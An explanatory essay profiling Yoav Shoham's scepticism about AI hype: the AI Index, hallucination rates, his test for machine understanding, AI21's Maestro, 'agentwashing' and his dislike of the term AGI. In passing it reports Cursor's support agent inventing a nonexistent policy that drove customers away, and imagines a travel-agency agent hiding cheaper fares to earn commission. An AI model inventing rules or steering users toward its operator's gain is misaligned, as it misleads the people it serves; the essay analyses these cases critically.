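# Yoav Shoham on AI hype and genuine progress

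## Who Shoham is and how the AI Index shaped his view of progress

Yoav Shoham is an Israeli computer scientist, a professor emeritus at Stanford University and a co-founder of AI21 Labs, a Tel Aviv company that builds language models. In 2017 he also started the AI Index, an annual Stanford report of data on AI research, performance, investment and use. He thinks AI is important and will become more so, but that companies, investors and commentators routinely credit it with more than it can dependably do. "I support measured enthusiasm," he told the Israeli business site CTech in a spring 2026 interview, *Both the utopia and apocalypse scenarios ignore AI's limitations*.

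### A career that began in a boom

Shoham grew up in Haifa and studied computer science at the Technion. By his own account he was reluctant, because he had wanted to be an architect but doubted his drawing ability. He was drawn to artificial intelligence because it let him work on philosophical questions for a computer scientist's pay. He began a doctorate at Yale in 1982 and finished it in 1986, according to his official Stanford Engineering profile, *Yoav Shoham*. He then taught at Stanford for about three decades. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", was at his first faculty meeting.

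Coursera's biography *Yoav Shoham* lists his research interests as logic-based knowledge representation, game theory and electronic commerce. Knowledge representation means writing down facts and rules in a form that lets a machine draw conclusions. Game theory is the mathematics of choices whose outcome depends on what others choose. It applies directly to software agents, which are programs that act for someone and have to deal with other programs doing the same. Shoham published a definition of such agents in 1993. He also founded TradingDynamics, which the software firm Ariba bought, and Katango and Timeful, which Google bought.

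A student who started in AI in 1982 arrived during a boom. Shoham remembers the 1980s as a wave of "conferences, funding, excitement" and the 1990s as a letdown. People in the field call such a slump an "AI winter", which Wikipedia's *AI winter* defines as a period of reduced funding and interest in AI research. The phrase dates from 1984, when the field's main American society held a public debate on the topic at its annual meeting, so at least some researchers expected a downturn. In the dominant method of the time, symbolic AI, programmers wrote explicit rules about some part of the world, and the machine reasoned from them. Shoham told CTech that this approach had value but was limited, and that the technology fell short of what had been promised.

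His own work in logic belonged to that symbolic tradition, so the disappointment he describes was partly his own side's. This may also explain why he still expects researchers to eventually combine symbolic methods with the statistical ones that displaced them. He draws a rule of thumb from the history, that more hype now means harsher disappointment later. A few cycles are weak evidence for a rule, though he saw one of them from the inside.

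### AI21 and the language model

After returning to Israel, Shoham founded AI21 in 2017 with Ori Goshen and Amnon Shashua. They believed deep statistical learning would work on language five years before ChatGPT made the idea famous. Their first product, Wordtune, helped people write. The company had raised $118 million by the time of CTech's interview *The future of generative AI will be in its precision*, around the winter of 2022–23, and about $600 million by the spring of 2026.

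A large language model (LLM) is a statistical model trained on huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. In training, an algorithm feeds the model a stretch of text, has it assign a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and then adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, to make the real continuation more probable. In use, the model produces one fragment, appends it to the text and repeats the step. This procedure favours text that resembles what an informed person would write, but it does not check whether a statement is true. The likeliest continuation is usually correct on subjects that the training text covers well, but it may be false on thinly covered ones, even though the prose sounds just as assured. Researchers call a false statement presented as fact a hallucination.

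Shoham, an amateur sculptor, once asked Gemini and ChatGPT whether a piece of stone was natural. Both gave sensible-sounding arguments based on its shape, hairline marks and supposed name, but the arguments were no guide to what the stone was. A mistake like this does a sculptor little harm, and Shoham contrasts it with a surgeon deciding to operate based on wrong information.

AI21 met the same problem as a business. Competing for consumers was too expensive, so the company turned to enterprises, which Shoham says won't trust a system that is wrong 5% of the time. He now calls language models "necessary but not sufficient". The company's newer product, Maestro, wraps models in a larger system meant to reduce their errors, so his criticism of bare language models is also an argument for what AI21 sells. That doesn't make the criticism wrong, but it is a reason to look for evidence from people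 without a commercial interest.

### What the AI Index counted

The Index began in the same year as the company. Shoham conceived it and recruited a steering committee of Raymond Perrault of SRI International, the MIT economist Erik Brynjolfsson, and Jack Clark, then at OpenAI. According to Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* (2017), AI100, Stanford's hundred-year study of AI, funded it along with Google, Microsoft and Toutiao. Shoham complained that people were "flying blind" when they discussed AI because they lacked the data to judge what was going on. In *Towards the AI Index*, Shoham (2017) argued that the attention AI receives obliges researchers to communicate clearly about which areas are advancing and how fast, and that debate about a subject with "more unknowns than knowns" needs to be based on fact.

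Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) divides its data into two main groups. "Volume of activity" includes conference attendance and venture capital investment in start-ups, while "technical performance" covers how well systems did at tasks such as understanding images and proving theorems. The committee also tried out a composite, the AI Vibrancy Index, which combined academic and industrial trends into a single measure of the field's liveliness.

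Among the activity counts, active AI start-ups had multiplied by 14 since 2000 and venture investment by six. AI publishing had grown ninefold in 20 years, and enrolment in Stanford's introductory machine-learning course 45-fold in 30. Such figures need careful interpretation. Together, the first two mean that venture money per start-up had fallen by more than half (6/14 is about 0.43). The growth in investment also depends on the starting year, because 2000 was part of the dot-com boom, when venture money was unusually plentiful.

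A larger gap in the Index is that its counts of activity show how many people are betting on AI, which can rise in a bubble as well as after a breakthrough. Shoham remembers conferences, funding and excitement in the 1980s too, and an index of conference attendance and investment would presumably have climbed until shortly before the AI winter. In a May 2022 piece that Brianna White reposted on a trade association's forum, the Forbes columnist Gil Press complained that the Index neither defined AI nor measured its real-world impact, by which he meant successful, significant and lasting deployments.

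### Human-level scores

That leaves technical performance as the way to tell progress from enthusiasm. The 2017 committee's main warning was against adding up results in this area and concluding that machines are approaching human intelligence. Machines had matched or beaten people at chess, Go and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and were close to human level in recognising images and speech.

The committee's counterexample concerned Chinese characters, and BloombergQuint's *Artificial Intelligence Still Isn't a Game Changer* (2017) repeated it within days. A person who can read Chinese characters can probably also follow spoken Chinese, knows something about Chinese culture and could recommend a dish in a Chinese restaurant. Human abilities come in groups, so a person's score on one test is decent evidence of related skills. In 2017, each of those tasks required a quite different AI system, so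 a program that matched people at reading characters gave no evidence of the other abilities. Brynjolfsson added that such systems could not adapt even to slight changes in the task.

The details of this example are out of date, since a single language model can now read the characters, discuss the culture and suggest the dish. Its caution about inference has held up better. Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2026), a chapter of the latest Index, reports that Google's Gemini Deep Think scored at gold-medal level in the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analogue clocks got 50.1% right, against 90.1% for people. Almost anyone who can win an olympiad medal can read a clock. The scores will date quickly, but they show that even a very general system may not have the same strengths and weaknesses as a person.

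### Rankings, and a grain of salt

The second edition came out in December 2018, with Shoham chairing a larger committee. In *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report*, Shoham, Perrault and colleagues (2018) conceded that the first edition had focused too heavily on North America. Interest in comparing countries grew as coverage widened, and in *The AI Index 2019 Annual Report*, Perrault, Shoham and colleagues (2019) included a chapter on national strategies and "Global AI Vibrancy".

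In Globes' *Yoav Shoham* (March 2025), the interviewer told Shoham that Israel had slipped in the international AI rankings. He replied that one has to take them with "a grain of salt", and that he knew this well because he had built the leading one. He was right about the method. A composite ranking adds together things that have no common unit, so somebody has to choose the weights. If a ranking counted only papers and investment, and one country published twice as many papers as its neighbour but attracted half the investment, the weights would decide which came first. Shoham was also advising Israel's national AI programme, which the interviewer was criticising, so the point was convenient for him.

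### Reliability in the 2026 edition

Shoham no longer runs the Index. *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026 (9th edition)* (Sajadieh, 2026) lists Yolanda Gil and Raymond Perrault as co-chairs, so the new edition is a useful check on his favourite theme.

Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), another chapter, now defines reliability in terms of acceptable performance within the scope a system was designed for, and gives the example of a team that sets its failure thresholds before launch. Nearly all leading developers publish capability test scores, but few publish results on a shared set of safety and factuality tests. The editors rely on outside evaluators for data on hallucination. On a test of 6,000 factual questions by the firm Artificial Analysis, hallucination rates across 26 models ranged from 22% to 94%. The rate covers only the questions a model fails to answer correctly and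 measures how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining to answer, so a model can lower its rate by declining more often.

Summarising a document supplied to the model is easier. On a test of this by the company Vectara, the 15 models in the Index's chart introduced false information in 1.8% to 5.4% of cases. AI21's Jamba Mini 2 did so in about 5%, one of the higher rates in the group. A year earlier, Shoham had told Globes that businesses using Jamba saw "almost zero errors". The figures don't contradict him outright, because the test used news summaries rather than bank inquiries and the models may differ. But he also says that a supplier with a 5% error rate loses its customers' trust.

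The editors report that agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks over several steps, fail roughly one in three attempts on structured tests. One of these tests, τ-bench, has agents handle customer requests under company rules, and the leading models succeeded between 62.9% and 70.2% of the time. The Index's published figure is for a single try, so it doesn't show whether an agent fails on the same 30% of tasks every time, which a company could plan around, or on a different 30% each day. Shoham worries largely about the second case, which a company could not plan around.

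### How old the scepticism is

The dates mostly contradict the suspicion that Shoham developed his doubts only after better-funded rivals overtook AI21. But some of the sharpest lines in the coverage of the first Index came from other people. In MIT Technology Review's *Progress in AI isn't as Impressive as You Might Think* (2017), Brynjolfsson calls artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, a long way off, and the Oxford computer scientist Michael Wooldridge sees an "AI bubble". The committee wrote the passage on Chinese characters, and the BloombergQuint columnist claimed that deep learning does not deserve to be called intelligent.

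At the launch on November 30, 2017, Shoham said that AI had made "truly amazing strides" in a decade but still lacked the common sense of "even a 5-year-old". He went further in December 2018, in Stanford News' *A Stanford-led survey of trends in artificial intelligence finds advances*, dismissing an AI takeover as science fiction and saying of human creativity, fairness and emotions that "machines can't even come close". His claim about creativity has not held up, at least if an olympiad-level mathematical proof counts as creative. In the same article he called language the "ultimate frontier" of AI research and saw "tons of opportunity" in teaching machines to read. The article introduced him as a Stanford professor and did not mention that he had a year-old company working on machine reading.

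There are few sources for his views between then and his interview with CTech around the winter of 2022–23, shortly after ChatGPT appeared. He said in the interview that language models tend to give confident answers that are often amazingly on point and often are not, and that anyone writing to a customer "can't get it wrong". He expected the tools to become much more precise.

Shoham has long been cautious about AI, but his criticism has changed. In 2017 and 2018 he said that machines lacked general intelligence and human qualities. His most frequent complaint now is that a fluent system can be wrong without warning, which he began to make only once such systems were in wide use. His commercial interest changed over the same years. As a founder who had just committed to language models, he had every reason to promote AI in 2017, so his restraint then counts in his favour. By the time of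 the later interview, AI21 was selling language tools to developers and could hope to use precision as a selling point.

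## Impressive answers and dependable ones

Shoham made his fullest case against fluent but unreliable systems in *AI ‘prompt and pray’ hasn’t cut it in the enterprise*, a February 2025 article for Fortune. He starts from the fact that an LLM samples its answers from a probability distribution, so the same question may get an excellent answer one day and a bad one the next. He uses "prompt and pray" to mean asking such a model a question and hoping the answer is right.

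Shoham thinks LLMs are unreliable by nature because they are probabilistic, but that doesn't follow. A probabilistic model can put 99.999% of its probability on the right answer, and a program with no randomness can be wrong every time. Randomness helps explain why users can't tell in advance which answers will be bad, but they can only find out how many are bad by measuring.

His next premise is that some of the bad answers are nonsense surrounded by good prose. He told Globes that mistakes and invented content are hard to spot in long passages of text. He told CTech that readers can catch them on a subject they know well, but that people often consult a model about subjects they don't.

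Whether an error rate is acceptable can also depend on how much a mistake costs. In business, Shoham says, someone who is brilliant 95% of the time and talks nonsense the other 5% is "dead". His contrast between the sculptor and the surgeon can be put in terms of money. Suppose that a good answer saves a company $10 of work and that nobody checks the answers. At a 5% nonsense rate, the company gains an average of about $7 per answer if each nonsensical one costs it $50, but loses about $40 if each costs $1,000. Shoham offers no measurement behind the 5%, so it is best read as an illustration.

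He draws the line a little differently in the CTech interview, where he accepts statistical prediction in fields with no objective truth, such as weather forecasting, but not where a correct answer exists. Weather forecasting doesn't fit, because whether it will rain tomorrow does have a correct answer. Forecasts are useful because they come with a probability that anyone can later compare with the weather, while an LLM's nonsense usually comes without one.

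### A test for understanding

In *Understanding Understanding* (2024), Shoham and Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, turned this complaint into a definition of understanding. Both listed AI21 as an affiliation. They were impatient with the debate over whether LLMs "really" understand, in which one side asserts that understanding needs a model of the world and the other denies it. They followed philosophical pragmatism, which finds a concept's meaning in its observable consequences, so they judged an agent only by its answers.

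They begin with a scope, meaning a set of questions and a probability of drawing each one. The probabilities can reflect importance as well as frequency, so a medical scope could give extra weight to decisions about surgery. Every answer gets a score from 0 to 1, and an answer that scores 0 is "ridiculous". An agent understands the scope if it meets two conditions:

- Its average score is at least a passing grade, for example 0.7.
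- Its probability of giving a ridiculous answer is below a very small threshold.

A system may therefore make ordinary mistakes. It may also answer "I don't know", which deserves a high score if the question is a famous open problem but perhaps a zero if it is 1 + 1.

They choose the threshold by asking how many questions in a row the agent should answer without giving a ridiculous answer. If each answer has probability r of being ridiculous, the chance of none in 100 independent questions is (1 − r)^100. Setting that to 95% gives r = 1 − 0.95^(1/100), about 0.0005, or one ridiculous answer in roughly 1,950.

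Confirming such a low rate takes a lot of questions. An examiner who wants 95% confidence needs a run so long that an agent sitting exactly at the threshold would get through it cleanly only 5% of the time. That means solving (1 − r)^n = 0.05, which gives an n of roughly 5,800. The same two formulas work for other rates:

| Rate of ridiculous answers | Chance of a clean run of 100 | Clean random answers needed to confirm the rate is no higher |
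|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.6% | about 60 |
| 1% | 37% | about 300 |
| 0.1% | 90% | about 3,000 |
| 0.0513% | 95% | about 5,800 |

A system with Shoham's 5% nonsense rate would almost never answer 100 questions without giving some nonsense, and would more likely than not give some within the first 14. Even 1,000 answers in a row without nonsense are compatible with a rate of 0.3%, at which about a quarter of 100-question runs would contain some.

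Failing an agent is much cheaper than passing it. Five ridiculous answers in 100 are enough to fail an agent under the paper's procedure, but Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest 10,000 questions as a rule of thumb for passing one. If people have to judge the answers at $10 each, the test costs $100,000, and the developer must pay again whenever the model or the set of questions changes.

Explanations can reduce the number of questions needed. Suppose half the questions in a scope are about multiplication and half about literature, and the agent supplies a correct procedure for multiplying. The examiner can then stop asking about multiplication and needs only about 2,900 clean answers on literature instead of 5,800. Shoham made a related point to CTech, saying that nobody can memorise every possible multiplication, so someone who understands it must have a short method that covers all of them.

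Only an unambiguous procedure counts, such as a piece of code or a database lookup. In November 2023 Leyton-Brown and Shoham told ChatGPT that event B happened during event A, and that C started after A did and ended before B did. They asked whether B or C started first, which can't be determined from this information. ChatGPT chose B and gave a step-by-step explanation. When they asked whether it was sure, it switched to C and gave another explanation.

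The saving also depends on two assumptions, which they acknowledge: that the agent really used the procedure it reports, and that it would use it reliably on every question the procedure covers. Shoham himself told CTech that language models sometimes make up an explanation after the fact, so by his account the first assumption can fail for a bare LLM. That assumption is much safer for software that calls a calculator and keeps a record of the call, the kind of product AI21 went on to sell.

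Shoham and his co-author concluded in 2024 that, by this standard, LLMs understood small scopes, such as the capitals of countries, but no demanding ones. They did not think the limit was permanent, and they quoted Alan Turing, who refused to offer the comfort that some human quality will always be beyond machines.

### "Almost zero errors"

Shoham's claim about Jamba is a good case for the test. In March 2025, he told Globes that the organisations using the model had come across almost nothing bizarre. He gave the example of the digital bank One Zero, whose customers might ask for their balance or the best way to invest.

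"Bizarre" is close to "ridiculous", so he was at least talking about the right quantity. But he didn't say how many answers were checked, whether they were a random sample, or who judged them. What customers happen to come across is weak evidence anyway, especially since he had just explained that errors are hard to notice. If the bank's staff had read 1,000 random answers and found no nonsense, they could have put the rate below about 0.3%. A bank that sends 10,000 answers a day could still be sending 30 ridiculous ones.

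His two sample questions are also very different. An account balance comes from a database, so answering correctly depends largely on the software around the model. The question about the best investment has no single right answer, so a scorer would first have to decide which advice counts as ridiculous.

AI21 used a more modest figure that same month. Globes' *AI21 launches Maestro planning and orchestration system* credits the new Jamba 1.6 with "over 90% consistency" in cited answers to questions about long documents. That figure leaves room for many errors, though it isn't an error rate, and so does Vectara's result for Jamba Mini 2. "Almost zero" may have been true of One Zero's simpler inquiries, but Shoham gave less evidence for it than his own paper requires.

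### Large musing models

When Shoham wrote his Fortune article, many people hoped that reasoning models would solve the reliability problem. These are LLMs trained further to write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. OpenAI's o1 was the first robust example, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had just set off a brief sell-off on Wall Street. Shoham thought reasoning models had value but still left users to prompt and pray. He proposed calling them "large musing models".

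He gave three related reasons. First, the number of possible chains grows exponentially with their length, and he thinks the models search them badly. Ten plausible options at each of 20 steps make 10^20 chains. Second, he said the models can't tell sound reasoning from text that merely resembles it. If each step is right 99% of the time and one bad step ruins the result, a 20-step chain is right only 82% of the time, although a model may catch some of its own mistakes. Third, he said the models can't match their effort to the problem. Users had reported o1 "thinking" for 30 minutes, which cost several dollars.

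Poor search and poor budgeting are engineering faults that developers can reduce. The failure to separate sound reasoning from likely-sounding text is a deeper objection, but Shoham only asserts it in the article and leaves the technical argument for another occasion. He also concedes that the chains sometimes end in correct answers, especially in well-structured fields with clear ways to verify a result, such as mathematics, and this concession has become much more important since.

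### From MRKL to Maestro

His remedy is what he calls an AI system, software that combines language models with search, tools, ordinary code and checks. AI21 had described one three years earlier in *MRKL Systems* (Karpas, Abend and colleagues, 2022), which Shoham and Leyton-Brown co-wrote. The paper proposed a router that sends each question to the most suitable "expert" module, which can be a language model or a conventional program, such as a calculator, a currency converter or a database connection. If no expert fits, the question goes to a general-purpose LLM, so the system still relies on "prompt and pray" for the least predictable questions.

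The AI21 team used arithmetic as its test case. GPT-3, working without a calculator, got every two-digit addition right but only 25.5% of four-digit and 9.3% of five-digit ones. The team trained a language model on single-digit sums to pick out the numbers and the operation and pass them to a calculator. This system scored essentially 100% on additions of up to nine digits. The comparison isn't quite equal, since GPT-3 saw only a few examples in its prompt, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

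The calculator was reliable, and the remaining errors all came from the model passing it the wrong input. Accuracy fell to 15.6% when the researchers trained the model on numerals and tested it on numbers written as words, but it was 98.7% when they trained it on words and tested it on numerals.

Maestro, which AI21 launched in March 2025, applies the same idea to a wider range of work. The user supplies a task and a separate list of requirements for the result. Maestro breaks the task into steps, produces several candidate answers in parallel and drops the weaker ones. AI21's *Walkthrough guide* describes the core as a cycle of generating an answer, scoring it against each requirement and fixing what falls short, and a log records the steps.

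The published results are AI21's own, and they show a real but limited gain. According to Learn Prompting's *AI21 Labs Introduced Maestro*, Maestro raised GPT-4o's accuracy on IFEval, a test of following explicit instructions, from about 85% to 91.9%, removing nearly half the errors. On FRAMES, which requires combining facts from several documents, Maestro reached 75%, against 69% and 59% for two alternatives. AI21's product page also promises confidence scores, which would address the problem of nonsense that arrives without warning, but it gives no figures for their accuracy.

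SiliconANGLE's *AI21 debuts Maestro AI planning and orchestration system* (2025) reports the company's boldest claim, that reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini answer more than 95% of prompts correctly when they run inside Maestro. The claim is awkward for Shoham because he had dismissed such models as musing the previous month, and he says a business is dead at 95%. The remaining 5% may be mild mistakes rather than nonsense, but none of these results distinguishes between them, so they can't show whether Maestro meets his standard.

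*Position* (2026), a paper on coding benchmarks, offers some outside support for the general idea. It states that the software around a model can shift its score about as much as a new model generation does. One of its two cited sources for this is AI21, so the support is not fully independent.

Checking the checker is a harder problem. If a model talks nonsense 5% of the time, a checker must catch about 99% of it to bring the rate down to 0.05%. Plushcap's *April 2026 Summaries* (2026), a digest of company blogs, describes an AI21 experiment in which Maestro used an LLM to judge computer code. The judge preferred short, clean solutions over less polished ones that worked, a bias human readers can share. AI21's researchers had to find this bias before they could correct it, which they did with more detailed instructions.

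Gilad (2026) reports in *עברנו חמישה שלבי אבל בשעה*, an interview with Shoham and his co-founder Ori Goshen, that AI21 has meanwhile cut 60% of its staff and released a new product. But the approach has spread well beyond the company. Shoham pointed out to CTech that ChatGPT itself is now a system that chooses among models and tools. This supports his forecast of where the technology was going, but it also means that AI systems, as well as LLMs, still fail.

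### Consistency in 2026

Some of the best recent evidence for Shoham's view comes from Google. In *Humanity's First Exam* (November 2026), Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models questions that are easy for people. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When they had to answer correctly across repeated tries and close variants of a question, the average fell to 86%.

The fall shows that many of the errors change from one attempt to the next. If a model always failed on the same 3% of questions, repetition would make no difference and a company could learn to avoid those questions. (A model that is right 97% of the time on each independent try gets five in a row right about 86% of the time.) Because the questions are easy for people, many of the wrong answers would presumably look ridiculous to them too. The exam probably overstates the problem for ordinary office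 work, because it consists of questions that some model had already got wrong, and visual perception accounted for 73% of the errors.

People are inconsistent too. Leyton-Brown and Shoham allow for this by setting their threshold above zero, because we credit people with understanding despite the occasional lapse. People also misread about one clock in ten on the AI Index's test, so a 5% error rate alone can't disqualify a machine. A fair comparison would give people and machines the same questions and count the ridiculous answers from each. Nobody will test a person on 5,800 questions, but many competent professionals would quite possibly fail to meet the 0.05% threshold.

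Shoham compares AI to a brilliant employee who could destroy the company with a wave of the hand. Companies already protect themselves from such employees with spending limits and second signatures, and can restrict software the same way. But those controls take people's time, which reduces what the software saves.

### Where checking is cheap

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures progress by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models had reached up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, according to METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. This is very rapid progress, but a 50% success rate is far below what Shoham asks of an employee or a product. The horizon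 at a 95% success rate would be shorter, since models fail more often on longer tasks.

Even a 50% success rate can be valuable if checking is cheap. At that rate, five independent attempts produce at least one success 97% of the time, though the true figure is lower because real attempts tend to share weaknesses. A good check will pick out the success. In the $10 example, a reliable check that costs $2 turns a loss of $40 per answer into a gain of $7.50, because the nonsense is never used.

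Mathematics is the clearest case. Lean is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from the earlier ones by fixed rules. In November 2026 Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, a kind of encryption meant to resist quantum computers, which an internal Claude model had found. The Record reported that the proofs are machine-checked in Lean. Lean rejects any bad proofs a model produces along the way, so the model's error rate affects the amount of work needed but not the soundness of the accepted proofs. People still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended.

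Shoham allowed this exception in 2025, and it has turned out to be very large. His case against reasoning models now looks weaker, because models he called musing have since done research mathematics. But his case for AI systems looks stronger, because a language model working with a proof checker is the combination of statistical and symbolic methods he recommends.

Most work has no equivalent of Lean. Software comes fairly close, because programmers can run automated tests, but the tests don't check everything. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers of three open-source projects reviewed AI-written changes that had passed the automated tests of a standard coding benchmark. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that they would have rejected about half. The models were older, and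 a maintainer may turn down code that is far from nonsense. Still, judging by these reviews, a programmer who relied on the tests alone would have accepted a good deal of code that the project didn't want. Shoham told CTech that AI is already excellent for brainstorming and for much routine work, but that nobody yet has a "fire-and-forget" assistant.

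## What he objects to in the words "agent" and "AGI"

Companies that sell an "agent" are promising roughly a "fire-and-forget" assistant. Shoham discussed the term in a July 2025 article for MIT Technology Review. Hospitality Net's *Don’t let hype about AI agents get ahead of reality* reprints the opening, in which he describes a Google demonstration from that May. A digital assistant helped with a bicycle repair by finding the right manual, locating a YouTube tutorial and phoning a local shop about a part, with very little human prompting.

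Shoham finds this exciting, but he objects to so many lesser products carrying the same label. Companies put "agent" on everything from simple scripts to elaborate AI systems, and because the industry has no shared definition, they can sell basic automation as something much more advanced. He calls this agentwashing. He wants sellers to say clearly what a product is supposed to do, how far it works on its own and how reliably it performs, though he doesn't insist on a rigid standard.

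A buyer should ask all of that, but more autonomy can make a system less reliable. A script that files expense claims by fixed rules has almost no autonomy and may run for years without a serious error. An agent that reads the receipts and decides how to classify them has more autonomy and can fail in more ways. A seller who calls the script an agent misleads the customer, even though the script may be more reliable.

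Shoham's main example of failure is Cursor, an AI programming assistant. Its automated support agent told users they couldn't use the software on more than one device, a policy Cursor didn't have, and some reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. In *OpenAI lit the spark, but real agents require more than hype*, a second article that month, for the Israeli newspaper Calcalist, Shoham calls this a fundamental behavioural problem and not an infrastructure glitch. But any chatbot can make up a rule. This one did damage because Cursor let software answer customers on its behalf with nobody checking, which can happen even when the software has hardly any autonomy.

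Shoham criticizes the word "agent", but in the same article he describes AI21's Maestro as an enterprise agent system. The label is defensible for software that plans its own steps, though his use of it suggests that he finds the word hard to avoid.

### The biased travel agency

Google has also introduced Agent-to-Agent (A2A), an open standard that lets agents from different companies exchange messages and divide up work. Shoham thinks communication is only part of the problem, because the agents also have to understand each other. A protocol specifies the form of a message, but two companies can still use the same term to mean different things. If one airline's agent quotes a "price" before taxes and baggage fees and another's quotes the full amount, both messages are valid, but the customer's agent will compare them wrongly.

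Even agents that share a vocabulary may have conflicting aims. In Shoham's example, a traveller's agent asks for quotes from the agent of a travel agency biased toward one airline, and the traveller probably doesn't get the best deal. Shoham gives no figures, but suppose the cheapest suitable ticket costs $400 and earns the agency a 5% commission, or $20, while the favoured airline charges $520 and pays 15%, or $78. An agent designed to maximise the agency's income will offer only the $520 ticket. Everything it says about that ticket may be true, but the traveller pays $120 more and the agency earns $58 more.

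Shoham says such dealings need contracts, incentive structures or balancing mechanisms. One possibility is a penalty for hiding a cheaper ticket. If travellers discover one hidden fare in four, the penalty has to exceed $232 (4 × $58) to make hiding fares unprofitable.

Competition might work better. Software can ask 50 agencies for quotes in the time a person takes to call one, so a single biased agency matters much less, unless the agencies all take commission from the same airline. Human travel agents had the same conflict of interest long before AI, which is some reason to expect that people can manage it, and Shoham doesn't consider it insurmountable.

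### The same complaint in 1993

Shoham had already complained about the word "agent" 32 years earlier, in *Agent-oriented programming* (Shoham, 1993). He wrote that people used it in such diverse ways that it had become "meaningless without reference to a particular notion of agenthood". AI researchers perhaps all assumed only that an agent works continuously and autonomously, he wrote, and "autonomy" was not precise either. In a later book chapter, *An Overview of Agent-Oriented Programming*, he said the same of "software agent", which had become popular along with "knowbots" and "softbots".

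He himself defined an agent as anything whose state someone describes in terms of mental components, such as beliefs, capabilities, choices and commitments. One of his examples is a program that works as an airline clerk. When it confirms a passenger's reservation, it commits to issuing a boarding pass on the day of the flight. The passenger then asks for a second seat on a conflicting flight. The program isn't allowed to double-book, so it asks its supervisor, who refuses permission. A programmer can design such a clerk by specifying its beliefs, capabilities and commitments.

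By this definition "agenthood is in the mind of the programmer", and Shoham accepted that even a light switch qualifies. People can describe a switch as a very cooperative agent that transmits current whenever it believes they want it to. The description gains them nothing, because they already understand how a switch works. He therefore set three conditions for using a mental term about a machine:

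- There must be a precise theory of what the term means.
- Someone must show that the machine obeys the theory.
- The theory must be of real help in analysing or designing the machine.

Under Shoham's 1993 definition, marketing a light switch as an agent is useless but not false, so the definition gives him no grounds to accuse anyone of agentwashing. In 2025 he distinguishes agents from scripts by their "real autonomy", a quality he had once called imprecise. His old conditions are more useful to a buyer, who can ask what calling a product an "agent" lets them predict about it.

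The early work also shows why the travel agency is a hard case. Shoham listed honesty among the constraints on his agents, and in the later chapter he assumed that they make only commitments they mean and believe they can keep. That assumption is reasonable in his other scenario, a car factory where one company controls all the programs. It is much less reasonable when the agents belong to strangers with money at stake, and A2A is meant to connect agents from different companies.

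Shoham warned in Calcalist that "agent" would lose its meaning before the technology matured. By his own account, the word had largely lost its meaning by 1993, and research on agents continued anyway, so loose usage alone probably won't ruin the technology. But it does more harm now because it can mislead people who are about to sign a contract, while in 1993 it mostly confused researchers.

Shoham has similar doubts about other labels. He told CTech in 2026 that "AI company" had lost some of its meaning because businesses that make limited use of AI now claim the title. AI21 builds its own models, so a stricter use of the term would suit it well. Shoham also told CTech that many so-called AI experts have no real background in the field. *Beyond experimentation* (Sharlin, 2024) reports that he doesn't believe "GenAI" truly exists.

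### "It's not a thing"

He is harshest about artificial general intelligence. "I hate the term AGI," he writes in Google Cloud's *Future of AI* (2025), a collection of advice and predictions for start-ups, and adds, "It's not a thing." The full title of an earlier podcast episode, Invested's *Yoav Shoham on What Machines Understand About Us* (August 2024), includes "How We're Wrong About AGI."

His reason is that intelligence has many sides. He says machines will "undoubtedly" automate more and more functions, but he sees no single point at which AGI will have arrived. The AI Index's finding that AI can win olympiad gold yet misread clocks supports his view. He calls the hype around AGI a distraction from talking concretely about the technology's strengths and weaknesses.

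Researchers who don't sell language models have made similar objections. In Cybernetic Forests' *What's the point of AGI?*, a co-author of *Stop Treating AGI as the North Star Goal of AI Research* calls AGI a weakly defined concept and says this is only one of the problems with using it as a strategic goal.

Still, a term can be useful without a discrete boundary. Children become adults gradually, but lawmakers set a legal age of adulthood. Shoham's test for understanding suggests a similar approach to AGI. An examiner could take the questions that arise in all office jobs, weight them by the hours people spend on them, and set the passing grade and the limit on ridiculous answers at the level of competent professionals. The weights would be partly arbitrary, as they are in country rankings, and two examiners might disagree by several years about when AGI arrived, but they would be disagreeing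 about something they could measure.

Shoham's dislike of the word doesn't commit him to a view on how capable machines can become. In March 2025 he told Globes that whether machines can compete with human intelligence is "a very open question" and that no one really knows. He added that artificial neural networks are far simpler than the brain. That is true but settles little, because a machine can be far simpler than an animal and still do some of the same things, as an aeroplane does when it flies.

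He guessed that machines would increasingly empower people over the next 20 years, and that in 200 years the question would be where to draw the line between people and machines, not whether machines will replace us. He told CTech that losing his phone already feels like losing a limb.

### Too dumb or too smart

Shoham thinks people who make the most dramatic forecasts about AI, such as that there will be no more programmers or that it will destroy humanity, believe the technology has unlimited potential and ignore its limitations.

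Globes asked Shoham about Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023 to warn about AI. Shoham said that he respects Hinton but disagrees with him, and that it is "a stretch" to go from an open question about machine intelligence to "death notices for the human race". His biggest concern is that AI is too dumb, because when it makes mistakes it talks absolute nonsense. In 2018 he went further, dismissing an AI takeover as science fiction. But if no one knows whether machines can match people, no one can rule out that they soon will, so his agnosticism is a better argument for taking the risk seriously than for dismissing it.

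Shoham worries that too much information, some of it innocently wrong and a growing share deliberately so, is eroding a foundation of liberal democracy. AI's ability to mimic people's voices and images "really scares" him. He can no longer trust that a familiar face on television belongs to the person he recognises, and he says this keeps him up at night.

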